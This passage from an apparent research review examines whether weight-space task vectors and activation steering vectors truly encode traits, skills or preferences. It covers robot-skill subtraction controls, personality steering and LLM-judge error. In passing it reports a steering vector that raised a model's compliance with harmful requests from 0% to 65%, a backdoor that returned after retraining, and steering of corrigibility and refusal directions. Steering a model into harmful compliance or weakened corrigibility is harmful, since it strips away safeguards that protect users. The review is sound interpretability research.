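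The clearest evidence of a gap between questionnaire scores and behavior comes from prompts. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 instruction-tuned models to adopt an agreeable persona. The persona strongly raised the models' agreeableness scores but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's conflicting opinion. A self-control persona likewise raised self-control scores without reliably changing how many risks the models took in a card game.

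Failing to predict one behaviour wouldn't prove much, because personality predicts single behaviours poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that correlations between human traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. They ran 88 tests of whether Big Five scores predict behaviour in 11 models. Three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. With about 54 observations per test, a true correlation of 0.20 would reach significance roughly 30% of the time, or in about 26 of the 88 tests. The link between traits and behaviour therefore seems weaker in these models than in people.

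Questions about the specific behaviour predicted that behaviour much better. When the models stated their attitudes or intentions for a task and then did it in the same conversation, the correlations were 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. The models may have been following what they had just written rather than a lasting disposition.

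Questionnaires designed for language models don't solve the problem either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about habits such as refusing too often and adding unwanted disclaimers. On average, the models' answers correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only 0.09, though verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly in 25 models, even though its scenarios closely matched the questionnaire statements.

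None of these experiments used personality vectors. Fine-tuning on thousands of dialogues might change behaviour more deeply than a persona prompt does, and a vector could change both self-description and behaviour in one model even if the two aren't correlated across models. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, provide some evidence that the two are linked. They used both dialogues and questionnaires to train a small network that turns a Big Five profile into an input that gives the model that personality. Judges then read conversations between two such agents and correctly identified which had more of a given trait 75% of the time. When the questionnaires were left out of the training, the judges were right only 51% of the time, and chance is 50%.

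The same paper found that methods can rank in opposite orders on questionnaires and in conversations. With Llama-3-8B, prompting produced questionnaire correlations of 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the format, while steering the model's activations produced only 0.15 and 0.45. Yet judges recognised the trait in conversation 77% of the time with steering and 64% with prompting. The steered conversations were very unnatural, scoring 2.6 out of 100, so the judges may have been recognising an exaggerated version of the trait.

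Even small changes to a prompt's wording can shift a model's questionnaire scores (Ma, Zhang and Weng, *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*). Repeating the interviews with several wordings would be a simple check on Sun and colleagues' results.

Some of their other experiments go beyond the questionnaire. They added the vectors to a version of Llama that accepts images and asked how each picture made it feel. Ten human judges found that models with a high-trait vector tended to respond more favourably to pictures that people high in that trait had liked. But asking a model how it feels still encourages it to play a character. Running the sycophancy test with the agreeableness vectors at several coefficients would be more direct. If sycophancy rose along with the questionnaire score, the vector would be changing more than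 how the model describes itself.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the vectors encode underlying traits rather than just English phrases, because they work in other languages. In Korean and Chinese versions of Llama, 18 of the 20 vectors they added moved the score in the intended direction. The exceptions were the high-conscientiousness vector in Korean, which lowered the score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism vector in Chinese, which raised it from 1.43 to 2.00. These results rule out a vector that contains only English wording, but they don't show that the vectors encode underlying traits, because a model can also imitate an extravert in Korean.

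### Style as a simpler test

Writing style avoids this difficulty, because there is no difference between writing a long answer and imitating one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, tested graded control on five styles. For each, GPT-4o-mini answered the same 7,000 everyday instructions in two contrasting ways, such as concisely and verbosely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on each set and took the difference between the two models, so their style vectors are contrastive:

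θ_new = θ_concise + λ(θ_verbose − θ_concise)

Wang and colleagues varied λ from −0.5 to 1.5 and measured how closely each style followed a straight line through the two trained models. Here λ = 0 is the concise model, not a neutral one, so λ = −0.5 extrapolates past it rather than reversing anything.

They then added the same vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has no deliberately extreme style. The table gives the two trained models' scores, the typical distance from the straight line (as a percentage of the gap between those scores) and the slope of the effect in the instruct model relative to the original slope.

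| Style and measure | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Typical error (%) | Relative slope in instruct model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise to verbose (tokens) | 39 | 203 | 12 | 123 |
| Easy to hard words (syllables per word) | 1.38 | 1.89 | 4 | 76 |
| Simple to complex sentences (distance between related words) | 1.97 | 3.88 | 4 | 51 |
| Positive to negative (0 to 4) | 1.43 | 2.69 | 12 | 35 |
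| Polite to rude (0 to 3) | 1.85 | 2.07 | 13 | 69 |

These are good results for graded intensity, especially for word difficulty and sentence complexity, where the errors are small even though the range extends past both trained models. The politeness result is weaker than it looks because the two trained models differed by only 0.22 on a three-point scale, so the classifier could barely distinguish them.

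Wang and colleagues found that mixing the two models' output probabilities gave larger errors than mixing their weights. Averaging probabilities can produce negative values when λ is outside 0 to 1, and they had to replace those with zero. Liu and colleagues found that mixing outputs worked better, but they mixed logits rather than probabilities.

The real test of negative coefficients is on the instruct model, where Wang and colleagues varied the length vector from −1 to 1. Answers grew by an average of 199 tokens per unit of λ. When they combined the vector with other styles, at coefficients from −0.4 to 0.6, answer length still changed almost linearly. Subtracting the vector evidently made answers shorter, without the breakdown that Sun and colleagues saw. Perplexity also changed smoothly with λ. One likely reason is that these vectors are contrastive, so they leave out much of what the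 two training runs share and already include training towards the opposite style.

The same vectors also changed other aspects of style. The rude model used simpler words than the polite one (1.30 syllables per word against 1.55), and its tone was 0.65 points more negative, about half the difference between the models trained to be positive and negative. Nearly the same differences already appeared in the training answers written by GPT-4o-mini. In this case, the additional changes come from the data, not from the vector arithmetic, so researchers could measure them before training any model.

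## Robot skills subtracted under controls

The most carefully controlled test of subtracting a vector used robot skills rather than preferences. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* subtracted one skill at a time from a robot controller and then reran all the others. It also tested the same vector with its sign reversed and a random change of the same size, a control that Shahriar and colleagues did not include. The experiment tests suppression and specificity, but not reversal into the opposite behavior, because the simulator recorded only whether the robot succeeded, and failing to open a drawer is not the opposite of opening it.

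### Ten skills, ten subtractions

The controller is a model with about 1.4 billion parameters that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements of a robot arm. It had learned ten simulated household tasks and succeeded at each at least 95% of the time. The researchers also trained ten experts, one per task, from a shared starting model. They calculated the skill vectors in the usual way, but subtracted them from the ten-task controller instead of the starting model:

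θ_new = θ_ten-task + λ(θ_expert − θ_start), with λ below zero

After every edit, the robot attempted each of the ten tasks 20 times. Whole attempts matter because each movement changes the next camera image, so small errors can build up into a failure.

In the table, "others kept" is the average, across the other nine skills, of each skill's success rate after the edit divided by its rate before. The last two columns come from a later test on new starting positions.

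| Skill subtracted | Its own success at λ = −1 (%) | Others kept at λ = −1 (%) | Chosen λ | Others kept, new positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | 0 | 44 | −0.75 | 78 |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 0 | 64 | −1 | 65 |
| Open top drawer, put bowl inside | 5 | 51 | −1 | 48 |
| Push plate to front of stove | 0 | 65 | −1 | 65 |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 15 | 64 | −1.25 | 4 |
| Bowl on stove | 100 | 44 | – | – |
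| Bowl on cabinet | 30 | 10 | – | – |
| Turn on stove | 100 | 37 | – | – |
| Bowl on plate | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Wine bottle on rack | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Five subtractions suppressed their target skill and kept an average of 58% of the other skills. Three did not suppress their target, and the other two destroyed every skill. One of the three, subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the cabinet, damaged the other skills more than its target.

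These outcomes seem to depend more on the model than on the skill. π0.5 is a larger controller whose experts were fine-tuned differently. In π0.5, subtraction cut the success rate to 0% for both stove skills in the table's resistant group. Subtracting the bowl-on-plate vector, which had ruined every skill in the first controller, left three other skills with an average success rate of 68%.

For each of the five suppressed skills, the researchers chose the weakest subtraction that brought success to 0%, then tested it from 20 new starting positions. All five skills stayed at 0%, although 20 failures out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate of up to 16%. The other skills kept an average of 52%, and the averages for each subtraction ranged from 4% to 78%. Four of the five subtractions also cut at least one other skill to 0%.

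The new positions probably made little difference, since the three edits whose coefficient stayed at −1 gave almost the same retention both times. The coefficient mattered much more. Subtracting the drawer vector less strongly raised retention from 44% to 78%, while subtracting enough to remove the last 15% of success with the cream cheese also removed nearly all the other skills.

This damage was avoidable. A controller that the researchers retrained on the other nine tasks could not open the middle drawer but succeeded at those nine 96% of the time, compared with 74% for the controller with the drawer vector subtracted.

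### A random change of the same size

In an earlier test on four of the skills, the researchers also applied a random change of the same size as a skill vector. The table compares the effects of this random change, of subtracting each skill's own vector, and of subtracting each of the other three vectors separately.

| Vector subtracted | Middle drawer (%) | Bowl on stove (%) | Bottle on cabinet (%) | Top drawer and bowl (%) |
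|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Random | 75 | 95 | 85 | 40 |
| The skill's own | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The other three, on average | 48 | 97 | 18 | 0 |

The random change lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, and by 5 to 55 points on individual skills. Subtracting the drawer vector lowered success at opening the drawer by 100 points, so its effect depends on direction as well as size.

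Subtracting the vectors for other skills is a stricter control than making a random change. It caused most of the drop in success with the bottle, which fell to 18%, compared with 0% when the researchers subtracted the bottle skill's own vector. Success with the top drawer fell to 0% whichever skill vector they subtracted, so the suppression of that skill was not at all specific in this test. A comparison with only the random change would have made it look fairly specific.

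Random changes are probably an even weaker control in large language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models' weights in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain distance, which was greater in larger models, then collapsed. Moving Qwen2.5-7B in the direction of an ordinary fine-tuning run damaged it at a shorter distance. Scores stayed flat mainly when they were based on the answers a model wrote, whereas measures based on likelihood changed smoothly. A random vector could therefore shift preference accuracy before it visibly changes a model's answers, so researchers should report its effect on both.

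### The same vector with its sign reversed

Adding and subtracting a vector change the same weights by the same amount, so the size of the change alone can't explain a difference between the two results. In the robot test mentioned earlier, the success rate was 0% after subtracting the drawer vector and 50% after adding it. Even with only 20 attempts each, a difference that large is unlikely to be luck.

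Adding the vector halved the controller's success to 50%, even though the vector came from an expert at opening that drawer. If success starts at 100%, subtraction lowers it by 100 points and addition by 50. The average loss, 75 points, doesn't depend on the vector's sign, like the curvature term in the Taylor expansion. The sign changes the loss by only 25 points either way. This split understates the effect of the sign, because success can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but general damage was clearly a large part of the result.

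This test covered only one skill, with putting the bowl on the stove as the control. Success on the control stayed at 100% after subtraction and was 90% after addition. The sign control is good evidence that direction matters, but weak evidence that the effect is specific to one skill, because the bowl skill survived every edit in the four-skill test, including the subtraction of its own vector. In the same test, subtracting the drawer vector cut success with the bottle to 15% and with the top drawer to 0%.

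### Stronger subtractions

The table shows success at each skill as the researchers subtracted more of its own vector.

| Skill | λ = −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 80 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top drawer and bowl | 85 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Push plate | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 90 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
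| Bowl on stove | 90 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Bowl on cabinet | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on stove | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

By −1.5 every task fails, including the controls, so a 0% score on the target task at that strength is not evidence that the vector is related to it. An effect specific to the target can only show up at weaker subtractions, and the useful range can be narrow.

The drops are sudden partly because success is all or nothing, and a robot can still push the plate when its movements are fairly far from the right ones. In a smaller controller, the cosine similarity between the predicted movements and a demonstrator's fell from 0.92 to 0.81 at −0.5 and to 0.26 at −1.

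The right coefficient also varies between training runs. The researchers trained the drawer expert three times with the same settings, and subtracting each vector at a coefficient of −1 left success at 0%, 70% and 5%. A longer vector doesn't necessarily reduce success more. The vector from an expert trained with a more restricted kind of update was about 1.7 times as long as the main one, but subtracting it left success at 95%.

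### Perpendicular vectors still interfere

The ten skill vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities between 0.003 and 0.018, but they still interfered with each other, as Erdogan's preference vectors did. Among eight of the skills, the cosine similarity between two vectors had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much subtracting one harmed the other skill. But a correlation would be hard to detect because the cosine similarities vary so little.

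Other sets of tasks had a similar average cosine but very different damage. In one set, where every task is to put an object in a basket, three of the four subtractions suppressed their target, but the other skills averaged only 6% success. The researchers suspect but haven't established that shared movements cause the damage. If this explanation holds, preferences would be at risk too, because a helpful answer and a safe answer to the same question draw on much of the same ability.

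Prediction error on recorded demonstrations was no better a guide to how well the robot performed. Subtracting the drawer vector from the vision and language part of the controller raised the error by 0.09 and left a control skill's success rate at 90%. Adding the drawer vector and another skill's vector raised the error by only 0.05 but cut the control skill's success rate to 0%. Preference accuracy could be unreliable in the same way.

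### Masking or removal

Subtraction may remove a skill from the weights or only mask it, leaving it present but blocked. To find out which, the researchers retrained the edited controller to open the drawer. After 250 steps it succeeded 85% of the time, while the starting model, which had never learned the task, was still at 0%. By 500 steps the edited controller had reached 95% and the starting model 100%. The edited controller's early lead suggests that subtraction had masked the skill without removing it.

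The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the edited controller had also trained on nine other tasks, one of which involves opening a drawer. It might have relearned faster even if the skill had been completely removed. The controller retrained on those nine tasks would have been a better comparison.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, argue for this kind of comparison in general. They prove that no test of a model's outputs can show whether information was removed or only masked, because there is always a possible model with identical outputs that keeps the old information in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. In one experiment, they edited an image classifier to suppress a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give a label the attacker chose. The trigger worked again after one to ten training steps, while a classifier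 that had never had the backdoor barely responded to it after the same training.

Relearning tests on language models give similar results. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one unlearning method to reduce a model's accuracy on selected text from 79% to between 66% and 71%. Fine-tuning once on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%. Some of that recovery could be new learning. But accuracy also recovered, more slowly, after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which is better evidence of masking because unrelated text can't teach the missing material.

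Subtracting a preference vector can succeed even if it only masks a skill, because the aim is only to change which answer the model prefers. A model that refuses medical questions after subtraction may still have the medical knowledge. If expert answers returned after brief training on unrelated text, that would suggest the vector controls whether the model uses its expertise, rather than encoding the expertise itself.

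### Applying the design to preferences

The full table of targets and controls is the most useful part of the design to copy. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a table for language models in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. Without any training, they turned directions in a model's activations into weight changes, which they subtracted from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They prompted the model to be evil, to hallucinate or to be sycophantic, and used a language model to score each trait from 0 to 100. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

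| Vector subtracted | Evil | Hallucinating | Sycophantic | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 | 92 | 68.3 |
| Evil | 0.5 | 94 | 71 | 68.3 |
| Hallucinating | 26 | 2 | 51 | 68.5 |
| Sycophantic | 63 | 89 | 15 | 68.4 |

Each vector worked best on its own trait, but subtracting the hallucination vector also removed most of the evil behavior. This spill-over does not show up in MMLU scores. Part of it may come from a weaker tendency to obey the prompts, which would lower all three trait scores. Running the same model without those prompts could test this.

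When Perin and colleagues subtracted a contrastive vector for hallucination from the same model, the trait score fell to 3. By that score alone, the edit would be a success, but accuracy on school maths problems also fell, from 77% to 0.3%.

The random and sign controls also work with graded text. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding random vectors to a model's activations left a quality score at about 3.22, while adding an analogy vector of the same size raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector lowered the score for analogies.

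Grading by judgement adds a source of error that the robot simulator doesn't have. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected result when a judge labels each response as showing a behaviour or not:

measured rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of responses with the behaviour that the judge labels correctly, and q₀ is the same share for responses without it. In their example q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If subtraction cut a behaviour from 95% to 0%, the judge would report a fall from 87% to 30%. The reported rate would still be above the 20% limit that the robot researchers used to define suppression, even though the edit had removed the behaviour completely. The measured effect of a random vector would shrink in the same proportion.

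Researchers can estimate q₁ and q₀ from some human-labelled responses, then solve the equation for the true rate. For alignment vectors, they should label responses generated at several coefficients, because a judge that is accurate on fluent answers may be inaccurate on the broken text that strong subtraction can produce.

Asking the same judge twice is not enough, because a consistent judge can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges can repeat their verdicts consistently while strongly favouring a response because of its position. Their bias towards long answers was small in all 21 models tested, so it is less of a concern when preference vectors also change length. A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how strongly judges' errors correlate.

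## Vectors added to activations

Perin and colleagues turned directions in a model's activations into weight changes. More often, researchers leave the weights unchanged and add the direction to the activations each time the model runs, which is called activation steering. This raises the same question about validity as weight vectors. Because steering needs no training run for each vector, researchers have tried it on many more behaviours and looked more closely at its effect on individual inputs.

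### How steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes, steering means choosing a concept, finding a direction for it and adding that direction at one or more layers. The usual direction is a difference of means:

v = mean activations with the behaviour − mean activations without it

h_new = h + λv

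Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The vector added to h is a difference between contrasting sets of activations. No value of its coefficient λ reproduces a trained model, so even λ = 1 tests whether the vector represents preferences.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by weights W. Adding λΔW to the weights changes the result to Wx + λΔWx, while steering changes it to Wx + λv. The effect of the weight edit depends on x, so it can be large for one question and zero for another, whereas steering adds the same λv for every input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) treats steering as a first-order approximation of a weight change, and reports that vectors derived this way control behaviour more accurately than those from existing steering methods.

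Unlike an alignment vector, a steering vector can also be used for measurement, because projecting the activations onto it gives a number for each input. Ma and colleagues use this to estimate a model's personality by finding how far a neutral prompt's activations lie along the line from trait-suppressing prompts to trait-promoting ones. If the neutral prompt is 30% of the way along, and a judge scores answers to the suppressing prompts at 10 and answers to the promoting prompts at 90, the estimate is 34.

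### Positive averages, mixed individual effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions, then added it while the model answered 500 others. They recorded how much the logit of the intended answer rose relative to that of the other answer.

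The average effect across the datasets was positive for all seven prompt formats used to build vectors. But on about a third of inputs, steering made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. If the effects within a dataset follow a bell curve, the average effect is 1.9 times the standard deviation between inputs when the share is 3%, 0.4 times when it is a third, and zero when it is 50%.

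Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would respond well to the vectors. Directional agreement is how closely the activation difference for each training question lines up with the overall vector. Separability, measured by the index d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages along the vector, relative to the spread within each group. When either measure was higher, the vector tended to have larger effects and to shift behaviour in the wrong direction on fewer inputs. The two measures correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence.

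Vectors from different prompt formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well. Within one format, new samples of 200 or more questions gave nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. A procedure can therefore produce nearly the same vector every time even though other directions work about as well.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, Braun (2025) argues that many behaviours don't correspond to a straight direction, so a single constant vector approximates them badly. The geometric results fit this explanation, but they could also arise because some of the datasets are ambiguous or mix several behaviours, which would scatter the training differences too.

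### Predicting which vectors will work

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between the separation of a behaviour's training examples and its trait score under steering. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, double spacing, sycophancy and imitating Marie Curie, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The correlation was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

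This may not contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two papers used different measures. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the averages, which ignores the spread. Two groups whose averages differ by 10 with a standard deviation of 20 overlap far more than two whose averages differ by 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which barely overlap. Bas and Novak also used the trait score as their outcome, not the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already showed would count as a success.

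More recent work tries to predict when steering will succeed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separability correlate with steering success across model families, even after controlling for major confounders. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calculated a score before steering that reflects how directly a concept in the activations feeds into the model's output. The score's rank correlations with the effect of steering were between 0.72 and 0.87. Steering had no effect where a concept was present but not aligned with the output. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict from the activations whether a single steering attempt will succeed, before the model finishes its answer.

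Bas and Novak's other results resemble those for weight vectors. Trait scores rose and then fell as the coefficient increased, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (91 against 88) but much lower on public figures (51 against 89). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to answer as a public figure such as Marie Curie. If alignment vectors have the same limitation, a vector for medical expertise would add an expert's manner more easily than an expert's knowledge.

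### Vectors with the opposite effect

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many vectors that separate examples of a behaviour well but, contrary to what one would expect, reliably suppress that behaviour when added and promote it when subtracted. They call these inverted steering vectors.

They worked mainly with attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. In Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, they computed a difference-of-means vector at each head for each of five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They kept only heads whose vectors separated the two kinds of example well, usually with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then steered one head at a time with more than 40 coefficients between −200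 and 200, and discarded coefficients that produced more invalid answers or made the model nearly always pick the same option.

For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then remeasured all 90 on separate questions. Most of the inverted vectors had a steady effect in the wrong direction. One for wealth-seeking in Qwen separated the examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, yet wealth-seeking fell consistently as λ rose.

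Torop and colleagues also counted all the strong vectors in Gemma, because choosing three of each kind can't show how common each kind is. The table includes only vectors whose effect was close to monotonic.

| Where the vector was added | Vectors tested | Minimum effect | Inverted | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 0.1 | 85 | 95 |
| Attention heads | 529 | 0.3 | 42 | 52 |
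| Attention heads | 529 | 0.5 | 21 | 32 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 0.1 | 4 | 13 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 0.3 | 0 | 9 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

Inverted vectors were almost as common as regular ones in individual heads, but they were rare and weak in the outputs of whole layers, where Braun and colleagues steered. Inversion therefore probably doesn't explain most of the inputs for which their steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Those inputs were a minority within each dataset, and the average effect was not reversed.

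Torop and colleagues compared how the two kinds of vector affected heads in later layers. Adding a regular vector shifted those heads' activations as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted one shifted them as if it were absent. The average shift distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.91 and could be calculated without generating text. They then used this shift to correct an existing method that steers many heads at once, reversing the sign at every head where the shift was negative. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

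They treat the shift as a diagnostic sign, not the cause, so they don't explain why some heads behave this way. One possible explanation is negative feedback. The signal that switches on an air conditioner is strongest in hot rooms, but strengthening that signal makes a room colder. A head that responds to a concept by damping it would produce the same pattern.

Alignment vectors are less prone to this problem, at least at small coefficients, because they are trained for their effect on the output. A difference of means reflects only which activations accompany a behaviour, so adding it may reduce the behaviour instead of increasing it.

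### Personality on both sides of zero

Some of the cleanest curves from steering are for personality traits. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five trait. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activations under system prompts that elicit a trait and under prompts that suppress it. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 to 100 for each trait. The table shows six of the ten.

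| Trait | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Subtracting each of these vectors lowered its trait. Adding the dependable vector had almost no effect because the model already scored 93.5 without it. Similarly, Shahriar and colleagues' base model already gave mostly expert answers. The self-interested vector had only a weak effect even at strength 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

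A low score for "outgoing" could mean that the model was solitary or just flat, so these scores alone can't show that the trait reversed. Feng and colleagues also used the Big Five Inventory, whose scales have two ends, and rewrote its items as scenarios because Han and colleagues had found a gap between self-reports and behaviour. For most vectors, the correlation between λ and the score was above 0.9. As with Sun and colleagues' vectors, the steps can be uneven even when the correlation is that high. The scores for "nervous" in the table have a correlation of 0.95 with λ, but successive steps add 6, 33 and 51 points.

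The vectors for opposite ends of a trait had strongly negative cosine similarities, whereas Sun and colleagues' ten weight-space personality vectors all had positive ones. Much of this difference is probably due to the contrast in the prompts. A prompt to suppress outgoing behaviour is close to a prompt for solitary behaviour, so the construction already includes the opposite trait, as did Liang and colleagues' training on swapped labels.

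Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found that three traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed monotonically with the steering coefficient on both sides of zero. They left out every coefficient that raised perplexity by more than 50%, so the result applies only to the coefficients they kept.

When Hoppe and colleagues trained vectors for several traits separately, the vectors interfered with one another, so they trained each new vector on activations that the earlier ones had already shifted. The table shows an attempt to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness, each measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

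| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Steering at random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The last row serves as a control for damage. Steering at random layers raised perplexity about as much as the successful method did but hardly changed the traits, so damage of that size alone doesn't produce the intended personality.

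### A direction for preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a vector represents a preference. The researchers say they have identified "a genuine preference vector", meaning that it tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context rather than a descriptive property. Their example of the distinction is an ice cream being good rather than cold.

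They began with choices. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B saw two tasks at a time and picked one to complete. From many such choices, Gilg and colleagues estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, so that tasks with higher utilities tended to win. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from the activations x at the end of the prompt:

predicted utility = w·x + b

The vector w is the preference vector, and b is a constant. The study tested whether w predicts preferences, whether its readings change when preferences change, and whether adding it changes choices.

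| Test | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Target task ranked first of 50 after changing one sentence of a biography | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Harmful tasks score above benign ones under an "evil" persona | Yes | No |
| Change in probability of choosing a task, from subtracting to adding | 0.94 | 0.06 |

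The vector made better predictions than a probe trained on another model's encoding of the task text, so it seems to use more than the task's content. One test of tracking added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. The changes in the vector's readings for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. Another test changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, from fascination with a subject to dislike of it, and the vector usually singled out the matching task.

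The evil persona was a harder test. With a response already filled in, Gemma's readings for harmful tasks were 4.52 lower than for benign ones by default, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The gap did not reverse for the text encoder's probe. At the end of the user's message, Gemma's gap shrank but did not reverse, and Qwen's gap did the same at both positions. The default vector also predicted which tasks the evil persona would choose, with a correlation of 0.24, even though the default and evil personas' utilities were negatively correlated (−0.15). This is evidence that the personas share something, though a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

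To test causation, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Over 150 pairs, this moved Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6% of the typical size of the activations. They chose this limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory. Steering also made the evil persona choose benign tasks, which counts against the vector merely increasing obedience to the persona prompt.

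Steering only one of the two tasks produced a change about half as large. For two benign tasks, nearly all of the change came from subtracting the vector, presumably because the model already rated most benign tasks highly.

In Qwen, the vector predicted utilities better than in Gemma but barely affected choices. That trial covered only 10 pairs, but coefficients up to 40 times higher did not help either. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and this may make a single direction less effective.

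When Gilg and colleagues deleted the part of Gemma's activations that lies along the vector w, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more of them. Deleting w resembles Harding's test for use, in which removing information about a property should make performance worse. But new probes could still predict utilities from the remaining activations, at least on familiar kinds of task, so much of the information was still there. The vector is enough to change Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that it is unique.

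Specificity is the hardest criterion to apply here. The vector also distinguished true statements from false ones. Adding it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some ordinary requests. All of these results could reflect preferences, because willingness to help with a harmful request is an attitude to a task, and the model may prefer stating truths to stating falsehoods. But if "preference" covers all of this, it is hard to say what would count as an effect on something else.

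A vector found before preference training may stop working after it. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the default vector's readings barely correlated with the new model's utilities (−0.10). In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a vector from the ordinary model partly carried over to versions fine-tuned for other characters.

### Tests that weight-space studies lack

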